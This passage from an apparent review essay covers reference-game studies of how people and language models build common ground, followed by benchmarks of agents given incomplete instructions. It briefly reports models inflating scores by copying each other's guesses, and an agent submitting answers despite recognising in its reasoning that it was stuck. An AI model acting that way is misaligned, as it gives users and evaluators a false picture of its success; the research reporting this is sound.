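Tracking a wearer's gaze without the wearer realizing it isn't joint attention, just as secretly watching the search for the ball isn't. People also look at many things without meaning to refer to any of them, whereas they usually point to get someone else to notice something.

EyeVLM's test of shared attention has the model judge two other people, like the infants who watched two adults pass a toy back and forth. The eye-contact questions in *LookAnything* are closer to what an assistant needs, because they are about whether someone is looking at the person wearing the camera. But the model only has to recognize eye contact in a picture, not respond to it.

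None of these experiments tested for joint attention, which would require giving an assistant the same gaze record each time and varying only whether the user knows the assistant has it. A user who knew might say "it" more freely, and the assistant could then rely more on the gaze record.

Smart glasses have no gaze for the wearer to follow, so they need another way to show which object they have identified. In *Gazeify Then Voiceify* (2026), the wearer selects an object by looking at it, a vision-language model describes the selected object, and the wearer can correct a mistake by voice. Gaze alone selected the right object in 53% of trials. Wearers then corrected 58% of the errors by voice, which brought the share of correct selections to about 80%.

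## Experiments in which people and models build common ground

People who corrected their smart glasses by voice had to repair each mistake separately. Partners who keep talking about the same things can do better by agreeing on a name and reusing it. Psychologists use reference games to study how they do this. In these games, a director describes items so that a matcher can pick them out.

### How partners settle on a name

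In *Referring as a collaborative process*, Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986) seated two students on opposite sides of a screen. Each had the same 12 cards showing tangrams, abstract figures made from seven simple shapes. One student, the director, had the cards in a set order, and the other, the matcher, had to put hers in the same order while the two talked freely. Eight pairs did this six times, with a new order each time.

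One director introduced a figure as "a person who's ice skating, except they're sticking two arms out in front". By the fourth round this had become "the ice skater". Directors used an average of 41 words per figure in the first round and 8 in the sixth, and pairs misplaced only 2% of the figures.

Descriptions also got shorter within a round, since fewer figures remained to confuse with the right one. In the first round, directors used about 4.6 fewer words for each successive figure, but by the sixth round the decline was only 0.4 words. Directors were increasingly relying on descriptions the pair had already agreed on. If only the number of remaining figures mattered, the decline should have been the same in every round.

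Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs explain this as a process of presenting and accepting. The director offers a description, and the matcher either accepts it, often with just "okay", or gets the director to improve it. Once both accept a description, they can build on it next time. In an earlier experiment, Krauss and Weinheimer found that speakers shortened their descriptions only if the listener could talk back.

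Psychologists call the result a conceptual pact, a temporary agreement between two particular partners on how to refer to something. A language model can learn from text what "skater" means to English speakers in general, but not that these two students use it for the fourth card.

A speaker who changes partners has to judge how much common ground they share with the new one. Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark (1992), in *Coordinating Beliefs in Conversation*, had directors play six rounds with one matcher and then six with another. They varied where the new matcher had been during the first six rounds, with eight groups in each condition.

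| Where the new matcher had been | Director's words per figure, last round with old matcher | First round with new matcher |
|---|---|---|
| Sitting silently beside the director | 9 | 15 |
| In the next room, seeing the figures and hearing everything on a monitor | 11 | 23 |
| In the same room, hearing everything but not seeing the figures | 10 | 46 |
| Elsewhere | 8 | 30 |

The first round took 70 seconds with new matchers who had sat beside the director and 128 seconds with those who had watched on a monitor, even though both groups had seen and heard the same things and the director knew it. This is close to the test that *Unconfounding Common Ground* calls for.

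The comparison is imperfect because people may pay less attention to a monitor, and because the word counts include the director's replies to any questions, so they partly reflect how well the new matcher understood. The difference in time between these two groups was clear, but the difference in words was only marginally significant. Still, the result suggests that adults, like the infants who interpreted a point according to who was pointing, treat an experience differently if they have shared it with their partner.

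### Overhearers

People also find a conversation harder to understand when they take no part in it. *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments by Schober and Clark (1989) in which people overheard a reference game and tried to arrange the same items. These overhearers did worse than the matchers in the game, who could ask questions and say when they were confused. Overhearers who listened from the start did better than those who began after the pair had settled on short names.

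A model that learns from other people's conversations is like an overhearer. The speakers clear up each other's confusion, but the model may be confused about different things. *It Couldn't Help But Overhear* (2024), a paper on the limits of teaching models grounding acts from recorded dialogue, describes overhearers as passively consuming the product of the participants' active work to understand each other.

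*LVLMs are Bad at Overhearing Human Referential Communication* (2025) reports a version of the overhearing experiment with vision-language models. The models read transcripts of two people playing a reference game and tried to choose the same cards as the matcher. No model, including GPT-4o, improved consistently as it read more rounds by the same pair. Zeng and colleagues report that human overhearers do improve, and the humans were also much more accurate than the models.

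The models in this experiment didn't have to describe anything, so wordiness can't explain why they failed. But they also couldn't ask questions, and a fairer test of whether a model can build common ground has to let it take part.

### GPT-5.2 as director and matcher

Zeng and colleagues ran such a test with pictures of 12 baskets that have no obvious names. The director saw the baskets in a set order and described them one at a time. The matcher chose from the same baskets and a few extra ones. They played four rounds, each in a different order, and could exchange as many typed messages as they liked.

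The team tested all four combinations of people and GPT-5.2 in the two roles, with 89 pairs in all. They told participants that their partner would be either a person or an AI, but not which. They gave GPT-5.2 the earlier messages, advised it to be concise, and turned its reasoning off so that it would reply quickly.

| Director and matcher | Pairs | Accuracy in round 1 | Average change in accuracy per round | Average change in words per round |
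|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person and person | 32 | 80% | +4 points | −75 |
| GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2 | 18 | 92% | −5 points | +11 |
| GPT-5.2 and person | 17 | 85% | −15 points | −25 |
| Person and GPT-5.2 | 22 | Below 80% | −1 point | −129 |

Pairs of people ended above 90%, while pairs of GPT-5.2 agents fell to 77%. Only the pairs of people got reliably better, and only they reliably used fewer words. Pairs with a human director and a GPT-5.2 matcher used 129 fewer words, but this drop was not statistically significant because these pairs varied a great deal. They also needed far more words and turns than any other combination.

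In the transcripts, people and GPT-5.2 used earlier rounds differently. By the third round, one pair of people was calling a basket the "scary rodent". Another human director referred to "the one we worked hard on last time", which only that director's partner could understand. But a GPT-5.2 director described a picnic basket in as much detail in round 4 as in round 1, and the GPT-5.2 matcher repeated most of the description back before asking for confirmation.

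GPT-5.2's accuracy as a director fell partly because it sometimes described the baskets in the wrong order in later rounds. For two rounds, one human matcher worked out which of two very similar baskets GPT-5.2 meant and placed the right one. In round 3, GPT-5.2 described a cat-shaped basket instead, so the matcher could not have chosen correctly. A director could fail to keep track of a list in this way even with perfect knowledge of what the matcher knew.

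When GPT-5.2 directed human matchers, it reused less of its earlier wording each round. A matcher who has learned one description of a basket may reasonably take a different description to mean a different basket. Some matchers asked clarifying questions at first and then seemed to give up. When asked afterwards whether the collaboration had improved over time, matchers with a GPT-5.2 director gave an average rating of 2.1 out of 5, and those with a human director gave 4.9.

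Of the four combinations, a person directing a GPT-5.2 matcher most resembles someone making requests of an assistant. These pairs did worst in round 1, before they had any history to use, so forgetting agreed names can't explain their poor start. GPT-5.2 had trouble with people's ordinary descriptions, and four rounds of practice with the same person didn't help.

### Changing the model's reasoning and its partner

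Zeng and colleagues also tried other settings for pairs of AI agents, running each at most twice.

| Setting | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning off (main experiment) | 92% | 90% | 84% | 77% |
| Low reasoning | 100% | 92% | 100% | 92% |
| Medium reasoning | 92% | 92% | 100% | 92% |
| High reasoning | 92% | 92% | 83% | 100% |

Zeng and colleagues conclude that reasoning produced no sign of common ground, because accuracy didn't rise steadily. But pairs that start at 92% or 100% have almost no room to improve. With 12 baskets, each misplaced basket lowers accuracy by about 8 points, so most of the changes in these rows could each come from a single basket.

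All three settings with reasoning finished at 92% or above, about as well as pairs of people. This suggests that much of the decline in the main experiment came from turning reasoning off, but there were too few runs to establish this. The agents' messages were still long and repetitive, so reasoning may have helped them keep track of the task but not led them to use shorter names. The team did not test whether reasoning also helps GPT-5.2 work with people.

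Pairs of different models did worse. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro finished at 50% regardless of which one directed. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 finished at 8% in one arrangement of roles and 63% in the other, and they were the wordiest pairs. These figures come from one or two runs each.

Jones and colleagues (2026), whose experiment Zeng and colleagues summarize, had pairs play 50 rounds with tangrams and swap roles each round. Pairs of people and pairs of AI agents both became more accurate and more consistent in their wording, but mixed pairs did badly. Prompting the model to write shorter, more humanlike descriptions didn't solve the problem.

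The two experiments had different results for pairs of AI agents, but mixed pairs had trouble in both. The tasks may explain the difference. In the game used by Jones and colleagues, partners couldn't talk back and forth, but both learned after each choice what the matcher had picked and whether it was right. This frequent feedback may have made it easier for the agents to learn which descriptions worked. They also had many more rounds in which to learn.

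### Scores that overstate shared understanding

Pairs of models can also score well without understanding each other. In *Measuring How (Not Just Whether) VLMs Build Common Ground*, Imai, İnan and colleagues (2025) had pairs of agents work out which of their three photographs they had in common. Each of three models played 50 games with a copy of itself.

| Players | Score out of 18 | Words per game | Turns per game |
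|---|---|---|---|
| People | 16.6 | 338 | 74 |
| GPT-4.1 | 15.0 | 800 | 15 |
| GPT-4o mini | 13.5 | 428 | 23 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 12.6 | 806 | 15 |

People exchanged many short messages, while the models exchanged a few long ones. GPT-4.1's score also overstated its ability, because the agents sometimes revealed their guesses and copied each other. Copying helps when both players have the same correct answers, which was true in about 37% of rounds. GPT-4.1 scored 1.1 points higher in those rounds than in the others, out of a possible 6, while people's scores hardly differed.

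A revised prompt included an instruction not to reveal guesses and a statement that shorter conversations would earn higher scores. With this prompt, the advantage gained by copying fell to about 0.3 points, and GPT-4.1 began to use fewer words and turns as the game went on, though the decline was less steep than it was for people. Some of the models' wordiness evidently comes from a lack of incentive to be brief.

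Poor vision could also make a model look bad at building common ground. In *TRACE*, Bingham (2026) tested six models that match images to text. Given a person's first description of one of 12 tangrams, the models picked the right figure 15–39% of the time, compared with about 77–80% for people and 8% for guessing. These models are simpler than GPT-5.2, which had no such trouble identifying baskets from another copy's descriptions. But a model that can't recognize a skater in a figure will struggle with "the ice skater" however well it remembers the conversation.

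### Shared words without a shared history

Partners who use the same words may have agreed on them, or each may have thought of them independently. Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific*, found a way to tell these explanations apart. They compared recordings of 42 pairs of people playing a tangram game with 45 pairs of GPT-5 agents playing an adapted version by text. The players saw 20 colored pieces. One player described a piece for the other to find, and they swapped roles after each success.

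The team then built artificial pairs by combining rounds from different conversations about the same figure. For example, if one pair has come to call a figure "the batman" and another calls it "the crown", an artificial pair combines a speaker from each conversation. Both have described the figure before, but not to each other. The overlap in wording should mostly disappear in artificial pairs if partners share words because of what they have said to each other, but it should remain if the words come from the figure itself or from habits that everyone shares.

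To make the comparison fair, Wang and colleagues chose rounds from similar points in the two games and tried to match them on the number of turns and on whether the guess was right. This produced 21 artificial pairs of people and 20 of GPT-5 agents.

In real conversations between people, about one turn in five contained an expression that the pair shared. This rarely happened in artificial pairs of people who hadn't talked to each other. GPT-5 agents shared an expression in about 98% of turns in both real and artificial pairs, so their common wording doesn't seem to depend on conversation with each other.

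The length of the agents' messages helps explain why. One GPT-5 agent described a figure as a "lime-green three-pronged crown sitting on a wide, low rectangle with a notch". GPT-5 averaged about 59 tokens per turn, compared with 7 for people, so two agents describing the same figure were almost certain to repeat some words. By late in the session, people had shortened their descriptions to about 30% of their original length, while GPT-5's stayed at about 90%.

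This result is strong evidence that overlapping words don't prove common ground, but weaker evidence that GPT-5 made no use of its partner's history. When 98% of turns already overlap, the measure has almost no room to show a further effect of shared history. Another measure, which tracked how much shared wording the agents used over time, was slightly higher in real pairs than in artificial ones. Wang and colleagues accept there may be a marginal effect.

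The measured gap for people may also be somewhat too large, because longer sessions give partners more chances to use the same expression even if they haven't agreed on it. Real human sessions averaged 78 rounds and artificial ones about 10. The difference in length was smaller for GPT-5, 20 rounds against 12.

Wang and colleagues mention other limits. They ended a session as soon as an agent gave away the target's hidden label, so GPT-5 agents mentioned each piece only 1.7 times on average, compared with 3.9 times for people. All the agents also saw boards from a single human session. These limits make it harder to say what would happen in longer games, but people had already shortened their descriptions by the second mention, while GPT-5 had barely done so.

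The agents were also all copies of GPT-5. Two copies of the same model share far more background than any two people do, and will tend to describe a figure in the same way even if they have never interacted. In Clark and Marshall's terms, they belong to the same very uniform community. They have little need for a conceptual pact, so their failure to form one with each other doesn't show that they couldn't form one with a person. The mixed pairs in the other experiments are better evidence of whether they could.

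With its long descriptions, GPT-5 succeeded in 95% of rounds, while people succeeded almost every time. GPT-5's success rate fell from 96% in the first 20 rounds of each session to about 92% afterwards. It was using a high reasoning setting, so reasoning doesn't seem to prevent all decline in longer games.

### Training on success and cost

Developers can train a model to use shorter names. Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, used simulated reference games between two copies of Gemma 3 12B, a small open model, with one copy trained as a listener. In each game, the speaker described four images five times each. Each time, it wrote four candidate descriptions, and the listener guessed an image for each description.

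The team turned these guesses into preference data. They marked the shortest description that led to a correct guess as preferred over every longer description and every description that failed. For example, if the candidates have 5, 7, 9 and 12 words and only the 5-word one fails, the 7-word description is preferred over the other three. The team then trained the speaker on these comparisons with a method similar to direct preference optimization.

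This is preference learning in which the listener's guess shows whether a description worked, so no rater has to imagine whether it would. The methods that reward a clarifying question according to the answer it makes possible have the same advantage.

The trained speaker then played with people who hadn't seen the images before. Over a game with photographs, its messages became 41% shorter and its success rate rose by about 15%. With tangrams, its messages became 29% shorter and its success rate rose by 27%. By the end of a game, people also responded faster to its messages than to messages from the speakers without this training.

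The reward had to include both success and brevity. A speaker trained only on success was more accurate, but its messages were much longer and grew by another 7% over the game. When Vaduguru and colleagues tested a speaker trained only on brevity, with GPT-5 mini as the listener, accuracy fell almost to chance.

These results show that an ordinary multimodal model can learn to shorten its descriptions in ways people can follow, without examples of people doing so. They also suggest why standard chatbots don't do this. Vaduguru and colleagues cite research showing that training on human feedback tends to make responses longer. Imai and colleagues add that pretraining data contain millions of image captions but hardly any long collaborations between partners, and that extra words take a model almost no effort to produce.

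It is less clear whether the trained speaker forms conceptual pacts. In training, the previous messages always came from a game with the current listener, so the speaker could learn to shorten any description it had used before without representing who had heard it. Vaduguru and colleagues could test this by replacing the listener halfway through a game, as Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark did. A speaker that kept track of its partner would return to longer descriptions only if the new listener had not been following the game. The human listeners could only click on an image, so the experiment also doesn't show whether the speaker can use a listener's questions or suggestions.

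### Inefficiency and misunderstanding

Clark and Brennan require only that partners understand each other well enough for current purposes. A 59-token description meets that standard if the listener picks the right figure, even if the description is tedious. It doesn't keep the partners' combined effort low, because the listener has to read every word, but its length doesn't show that the speaker is confused about what the listener knows.

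In the games with photographs, Vaduguru and colleagues found that some human speakers were inefficient too. They kept giving long, changing descriptions, and listeners took longer to respond to them. This alone doesn't show that these speakers can't understand intentions.

Understanding a partner's short name for something is a separate ability from producing one. Zeng and colleagues describe an experiment by Hua and Artzi (2024) in which models often understood a partner's increasingly short descriptions but were less able to shorten their own. In the overhearing experiment, by contrast, models didn't improve as they read more rounds. The results may differ because Hua and Artzi's task was easier. It used sets of only four photographs, so a word or two may have been enough to identify the right one even without remembering the earlier rounds.

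Misunderstanding was clearest when GPT-5.2 was the matcher and a human was the director. The directors gave fairly short descriptions and were willing to answer questions, but GPT-5.2 still chose more wrong baskets than human matchers did. Many of its questions were routine requests for confirmation, even when the description was already clear. In one game, the director adopted GPT-5.2's phrase "little feet" for a rabbit-shaped basket, and GPT-5.2 kept adding "red eyes" to its replies. It had found the right basket, so the extra words were only inefficient. Studies therefore have to measure accuracy and wordiness separately.

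A user who asks an assistant "can you fix the intro?" needs it to understand the short name more than to use it. If the assistant doesn't know which introduction the user has been discussing, it may rewrite the wrong one. Calling the intro "the two opening paragraphs of your cover letter" in its reply only adds a few words, and may even prevent a mistake because the user can easily check the assistant's interpretation.

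These experiments don't show how well a current model would do in that role. The newest models in them date from late 2025, and the main experiment with human partners used GPT-5.2 without reasoning. A better test would pair human directors with newer models that can reason. It could give the model the same record of earlier rounds each time, but vary whether those rounds were with the current director or someone else. A model that understands conceptual pacts should rely on "the scary rodent" more when the director using the phrase helped coin it.

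## Tests of agents given incomplete instructions

An assistant that rewrites the wrong introduction wastes a few minutes, but an agent (a model that uses tools to carry out a task in many steps) can do hours of work based on a similar mistake. To test whether agents notice missing information, researchers usually take a task with complete instructions and remove something.

### Removing part of a task

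Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, made 285 incomplete tasks in this way. They removed a goal (what to produce), a constraint (a rule or threshold), an input (where to find the data) or context (such as what a term means in a particular company).

One of their tasks takes place in a simulated software company. The agent has to open a folder of attendance records, use one file of attendance data and another of salary rates to calculate each employee's earnings for April, and save the results as a spreadsheet. The instructions name all three files. A language model first marks each piece of information in the instructions and scores it for criticality (how much harm a wrong value would do) and guessability (how easily an agent could recover the right one). The name of the attendance file gets 0.5 for guessability, because an agent could list the contents of the folder. Its priority for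 removal is

criticality × (1 − guessability) = 1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.5

The language model then rewrites the instructions to mention only "the attendance file". It also records a question that a good agent might ask ("Which attendance file should I use?") and the likely mistake, a payroll based on the wrong file.

Next, agents attempt incomplete tasks like this one several times without being able to ask questions. Pu and colleagues label a task outcome-critical if the agents always fail, divergent if their results vary, and benign if they reliably succeed. They discard any version that has become a different but sensible task. For example, removing the ages from a request for all users between 18 and 34 leaves a sensible request for all users.

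Finally, the agents try again with a tool for asking a simulated user questions. The simulated user is another language model that has the original instructions. It answers questions about the missing part and tells the agent to use its best judgment about everything else. The table shows the percentage of tasks that agents completed in at least one of three attempts, averaged over four or five models.

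| Type of task | Full instructions | Part removed | Part removed, questions allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using online tools (MCP-Atlas) | 96 | 44 | 73 |
| Office work (TheAgentCompany) | 66 | 30 | 37 |
| Code repair (SWE-Bench Pro) | 91 | 73 | 79 |

The drop from the first column to the second doesn't show how often incomplete requests fail in practice, because Pu and colleagues chose tasks that models could do with full instructions and decided how many of the incomplete versions would be outcome-critical. The effect of letting the model ask questions is more informative. On the outcome-critical tasks with online tools, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 14% of the time when it couldn't ask and 70% when it could.

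Vague wording can hurt an agent's performance more than leaving the information out. Pu and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Flash on office tasks, and it succeeded 30% of the time when they deleted the information and 19% of the time when they replaced it with a phrase such as "the file". They suggest that an agent may notice a gap in the instructions but make a confident guess about a vague phrase. People normally say "the file" when they expect the listener to know which one they mean, as Ann did when she asked Bob about "the movie", so the phrase gives no sign that anything is missing.

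### How often agents ask

In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) gave three models incomplete versions of the same seven office tasks, with 100 sessions per model. They told all three models in the prompt that critical information might be missing and that they should use a tool to ask for it. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, and Gemini 3 Flash in none.

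Every session lacked some information, so GPT-5.2's 52% clarification rate isn't obviously too high, although Gulati and colleagues call the model an over-clarifier. But GPT-5.2 completed only 3% of its sessions, while Claude completed 11%. This gap doesn't show that asking less is better, because the models differ in other ways and many of these tasks are hard even with full instructions.

How often models ask also depends heavily on the set-up. When Pu and colleagues used tasks from the same simulated company, GPT-5.2 asked in 87% of attempts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 79% and Gemini 3 Flash in 32%. On code repair, they asked in 81%, 11% and 0%. All three models are about a year old, so these numbers are weak evidence of how often the newest ones ask.

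As with grounding acts in conversation, a higher ask rate isn't necessarily better. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, therefore score an agent's questions with a version of F1. Precision is the share of an agent's questions that address a real gap, and recall is the share of gaps that its questions resolve. Their score is

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

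Suppose a task has five gaps. An agent that asks 50 questions and resolves four of the gaps has 80% recall but 8% precision, so it scores 14.5%. An agent that resolves the same four gaps with four questions scores 89%.

On database queries, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 91% of the time with full information and 39% when it had to ask for what was missing. It resolved 61% of the gaps, and 54% of its questions were relevant. GPT-5.4's questions were just as relevant, but it resolved only 23% of the gaps, and its success rate fell from 86% to 17%. Each task has three to five gaps, and an agent fails if it leaves even one unresolved.

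Agents that notice a gap in their instructions don't always ask about it. In 45% of the failures that Trinh and colleagues classed as alignment problems, Claude Opus 4.6 recognized in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway.

### When an answer still helps

An agent often can't ask all its questions at the start. Someone might ask for "quick pit stops", and the agent would have to check the database to learn that nobody had defined "quick". When Trinh and colleagues let Claude Opus 4.6 see the request but not the database, it resolved 11% of the gaps, compared with 61% with database access.

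Gulati and colleagues also measured how much waiting for missing information hurts an agent's performance. They removed the agent's tool for asking questions and supplied the information at fixed points, in messages such as "By the way, please give me the result in CSV format." They timed these messages by the number of actions the same model needed when it had full instructions. The table gives success rates in percent, again counting a task as solved if one of three attempts succeeded.

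| Missing information | Never told | Told at 10% | Told at 30% | Told at 50% | Told at 90% | Full instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, online tools | 40 | 78 | 50 | 44 | 39 | 80 |
| Input, online tools | 33 | 46 | 36 | 36 | 25 | 57 |
| Goal, code repair | 46 | 86 | 81 | 67 | 71 | 83 |
| Input, code repair | 63 | 100 | 92 | 79 | 75 | 83 |
| Constraint, code repair | 56 | 81 | 74 | 74 | 68 | 81 |

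A data-export task shows why clarifying a goal late can be useless. The user wanted a CSV file but had asked only for a format suitable for spreadsheet analysis, and all three models chose JSON. When they learned about CSV 10% of the way through the task, they produced the right file. At 50%, two of the three had to discard three to five actions, and by 90% all three had finished the wrong file. Missing inputs are different because an agent can look for them in the meantime. When a request didn't say which table held the customer records, agents eventually found it by exploring the database.

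Gulati and colleagues conclude that information about goals loses nearly all its value after the first 10% of a task. This is true of the tasks with online tools, but in code repair such information still helped a great deal at 90%. They also state in their abstract that an answer after the midpoint is worse than none, which most of these results contradict. The clearest support for this claim comes from a missing input with online tools, where 25% succeeded after a very late answer and 33% with no answer, a difference of two or three cases out of 28.

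The other rows also come from small samples of 18 to 31 combinations of task and model each. Some code repairs took only one action, so all five messages arrived at once, which makes timing look less important than it may be. The office tasks were too hard to show a clear effect, but in one of them, agents learned halfway through that a budget report should give its figures in thousands, and some introduced rounding errors while converting what they had already written.

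### The software around the model

To act as an agent, a model needs a harness, which is software that decides what the model sees and carries out its tool calls. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five models in each of four harnesses on 48 tasks, for a total of 20,160 runs. Each task had a complete version and six versions in which the goal, context or constraints were ambiguous or missing.

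On the incomplete tasks, agents asked for clarification in 26.6% of runs with a harness called NullClaw and in 8.5–10.7% with the other three. Ask rates varied about twice as much between harnesses as between models, mostly because of NullClaw. A company that measures how often its model asks in one product therefore can't assume the same rate in another. No harness was best for every model. Switching from OpenClaw to NullClaw raised one DeepSeek model's success rate by 8.6 points and lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's by 8.1.

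To succeed, an agent had to finish the task and follow all the rules in the complete version. The last column gives the estimated success rate if every request for clarification had received a full answer.

| Version | Completed | Followed the rules | Did both | Did both, if answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
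| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0% | 3.2% |

Agents without a goal often stopped, but agents without the rules finished about as often as usual and broke at least one rule every time they finished. In a scheduling task, the missing rule prohibited access to certain information. This result is partly a product of the design, since the environments included tools that broke the rules and the agents hadn't been told the rules. Still, agents are unlikely to close this gap by asking. An agent that doesn't know what to produce has an obvious reason to ask, but nothing in the request shows an agent that a prohibition is missing.

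The agents never received replies to their questions. When an agent asked for clarification, Huang and colleagues replaced that run's result with the average result of the same model and harness on the complete task. This is generous, because an agent that asked about one detail was scored as though the user had explained everything.

### Stating an assumption

An agent can also choose an interpretation and tell the user which one it chose. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) looked for this behavior in research agents, which search for sources and write long reports. Three junior researchers first used such an agent in their own work for two weeks and rephrased their questions when the answers disappointed them. Of 203 rephrased questions, 176 added something the first attempt had left out. The addition was most often the scope, such as a period or place (45%),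 followed by technical terms (37%) and preferences about the answer (33%).

Wen and colleagues then removed the same kinds of information from existing test questions and sorted the agents' responses into three groups. The table covers one of their three question sets, with every instance of all three kinds of information removed. The scores, which have a maximum of 1, measure how well the answers met the needs expressed in the original question.

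| Agent | Asked | Stated an assumption | Didn't notice | Score, full question | Score, stripped question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 with search tools | 18% | 8% | 74% | 0.61 | 0.22 |
| DR Tulu | 0.2% | 13% | 87% | 0.79 | 0.29 |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 1% | 6% | 93% | 0.84 | 0.33 |

The prompt for these agents included no warning that anything might be missing. On another question set, DR Tulu stated an assumption 51% of the time, so how often an agent states assumptions also depends on the task.

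The citations supported the agents' claims about as well as before, so the problem is hard for a reader to spot. One question was about using nebulized tranexamic acid, a drug that reduces bleeding, after a tonsillectomy. When Wen and colleagues removed the mention of tonsillectomy, DR Tulu cited real evidence but wrote mainly about patients who cough up blood, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42.

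In three of the four kinds of stripped question, scores fell further when agents stated an assumption than when they did not notice that anything was missing. Wen and colleagues suggest that agents may notice the gap mainly in questions that are hard to interpret, on which they would score worse anyway. The scores also don't measure the main benefit of stating an assumption, which is that the user can see and correct it.

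### Questions that help and questions people can answer

In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) studied which questions are worth asking about incomplete software bug reports. One model asked questions before another began the repair, and a simulated user answered them from the full report.

| Who asked the questions | Average number of questions | Bugs fixed |
|---|---|---|
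| Nobody | 0 | 22.4% |
| GPT-5 nano | 5.2 | 29.6% |
| GPT-5 | 5.1 | 35.6% |
| CLARITI, a small model trained to ask | 3.0 | 36.8% |
| Nobody, but with the full report | 0 | 41.6% |

CLARITI fixed only three more of the 250 bugs than GPT-5, but it asked 41% fewer questions. It also used 26% of its questions to ask about the error itself, such as the message a program printed when it crashed, compared with 10% for GPT-5. In a separate analysis of 700 incomplete reports, these details had the strongest link to a successful repair, though the margins of error overlapped.

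Only about 37% of the questions from either CLARITI or GPT-5 were answerable from the full report. The answerable questions tended to ask for something a user could see or copy, such as "Share the stack trace" (the program's record of where it crashed), rather than ask about the program's inner workings, such as "What is the middleware execution order?"

Vijayvargiya and colleagues also trained a version of CLARITI without the reward for answerable questions, and it fixed only 24.4% of the bugs. They conclude that unanswerable questions do harm by filling the repair model's context with useless material. But 34% of this version's questions were answerable, about the same share as for GPT-5 nano, which fixed more bugs, so something else probably contributed to the drop.

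Agents can recover more missing information by asking more questions, but they may need to ask many more. In *Ask Before You Optimize*, Ge, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested agents on incomplete requests for mathematical planning models, such as one for courier routes that doesn't say whether the couriers have to return to their starting point. An agent that wrongly assumes they do will solve a different problem. Claude Opus 4.8, the best of four models, asked about every important missing fact in 58% of runs. With DeepSeek V4 Pro and multiple-choice questions, keeping a running list of unresolved gaps raised the share of runs that covered every important fact from 51% to 68%, but the number of questions rose from about 2.4 to 10 per run. That is roughly 45 extra questions for each additional run that covered everything important.

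### Asking, assuming or looking it up

An agent can look something up without taking the user's attention, so it makes sense to try that first when the answer could be in the agent's files. For example, the agent can find the name of the attendance file in the folder. Another of Pu and colleagues' tasks requires a spreadsheet with sky-blue header cells, and if the instructions don't mention the color, the agent can't find it in the spreadsheet. Older spreadsheets might show which colors the user tends to choose, but not which one the user wants this time.

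Searching for an intention that isn't written down can take a lot of computation. In *AM-Bench*, agents with missing context processed about 166,000 tokens per run, compared with 107,000 for agents given the complete tasks, and still succeeded far less often. Wen and colleagues' research agents found more new documents when the question was missing details, but their answers fit the user's needs less well. An agent can still learn from a search what to ask about, as Claude Opus 4.6 did on the database queries.

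When looking doesn't settle the matter, the choice between asking and guessing depends on two costs. Asking is worthwhile if

probability that the guess is wrong × cost of the mistake > cost of the interruption

Suppose the agent's best guess about a file format is right 80% of the time, and answering a question takes the user one minute. If a wrong format takes three minutes to fix, guessing takes an average of 0.6 minutes of the user's time and is the better choice. If the user discovers the mistake only after sending the file to a client and then loses an hour, the average rises to 12 minutes and the agent should ask.

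Stating the assumption reduces the time lost to a mistake if the user reads the note soon enough. If the user always catches a wrong format immediately, the average loss falls back to 0.6 minutes, but if the user overlooks the note in half of cases, it is 6.3 minutes and asking is again better. A note at the end of a long report is easy to overlook, and it comes too late if the agent has already sent an email or deleted a file.

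Models adjust how often they ask questions when told how disruptive an interruption would be. Pu and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 either that the user was a busy executive or that the user was sitting beside it, waiting to answer questions. Across 300 attempts, it asked the executive 124 questions and the waiting user 266, compared with 186 when the prompt mentioned neither. The average share of each task completed was 6.6 percentage points higher with the neutral prompt, which drew 62 more questions than the executive prompt. It rose only another 2.3 points with the waiting user, who was asked 80 more. Claude apparently prioritized many of the more useful questions, but it skipped some worthwhile ones to avoid interrupting the executive.

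### What simulated users leave out

The simulated users in these tests, like those in the training experiments, have a complete written account of what they want. Wen and colleagues' junior researchers may not have had one. They rephrased their questions after reading an answer, and some may have worked out only then what they needed to know. If an agent had asked them about scope at the start, they might have had no answer, or given one they later regretted.

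In other ways, a real user can do more than a simulated one. Vijayvargiya and colleagues counted a question as answerable only if the original bug report contained the answer. A person could run a program again and copy the output, but the simulated user can supply that output only if the report already contains it. Some questions that would be useful to ask a real user therefore look worthless in this test.

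Removing details from a request also changes what an omission implies. People tend to mention details they care about, so if someone asks for a colored header without naming a color, a listener may conclude that any reasonable color will do. In the test, the user wants a particular shade of blue, but the researchers deleted it from the request. An agent that picks a similar blue fails, though a real user who made the same request might have been happy with it. Some behavior counted as reckless in these tests may therefore be a reasonable inference from how people talk, and training on the tests could teach agents to ask about details users don't care about.

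The tests also provide little evidence about how agents handle requests that rely on a shared past, because the simulated user and the agent have had no earlier sessions. For example, the user can't ask for "the same blue as last time" and expect the agent to know which blue.

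## Records of how deployed models handle unclear requests

Unlike simulated users, the people in logs of real conversations wanted something and knew what had led them to ask. But a log usually contains only what they typed, so researchers look for signs of trouble in what users did next, such as correcting the model, rephrasing the request or starting again.

### Questions and corrections in chat logs

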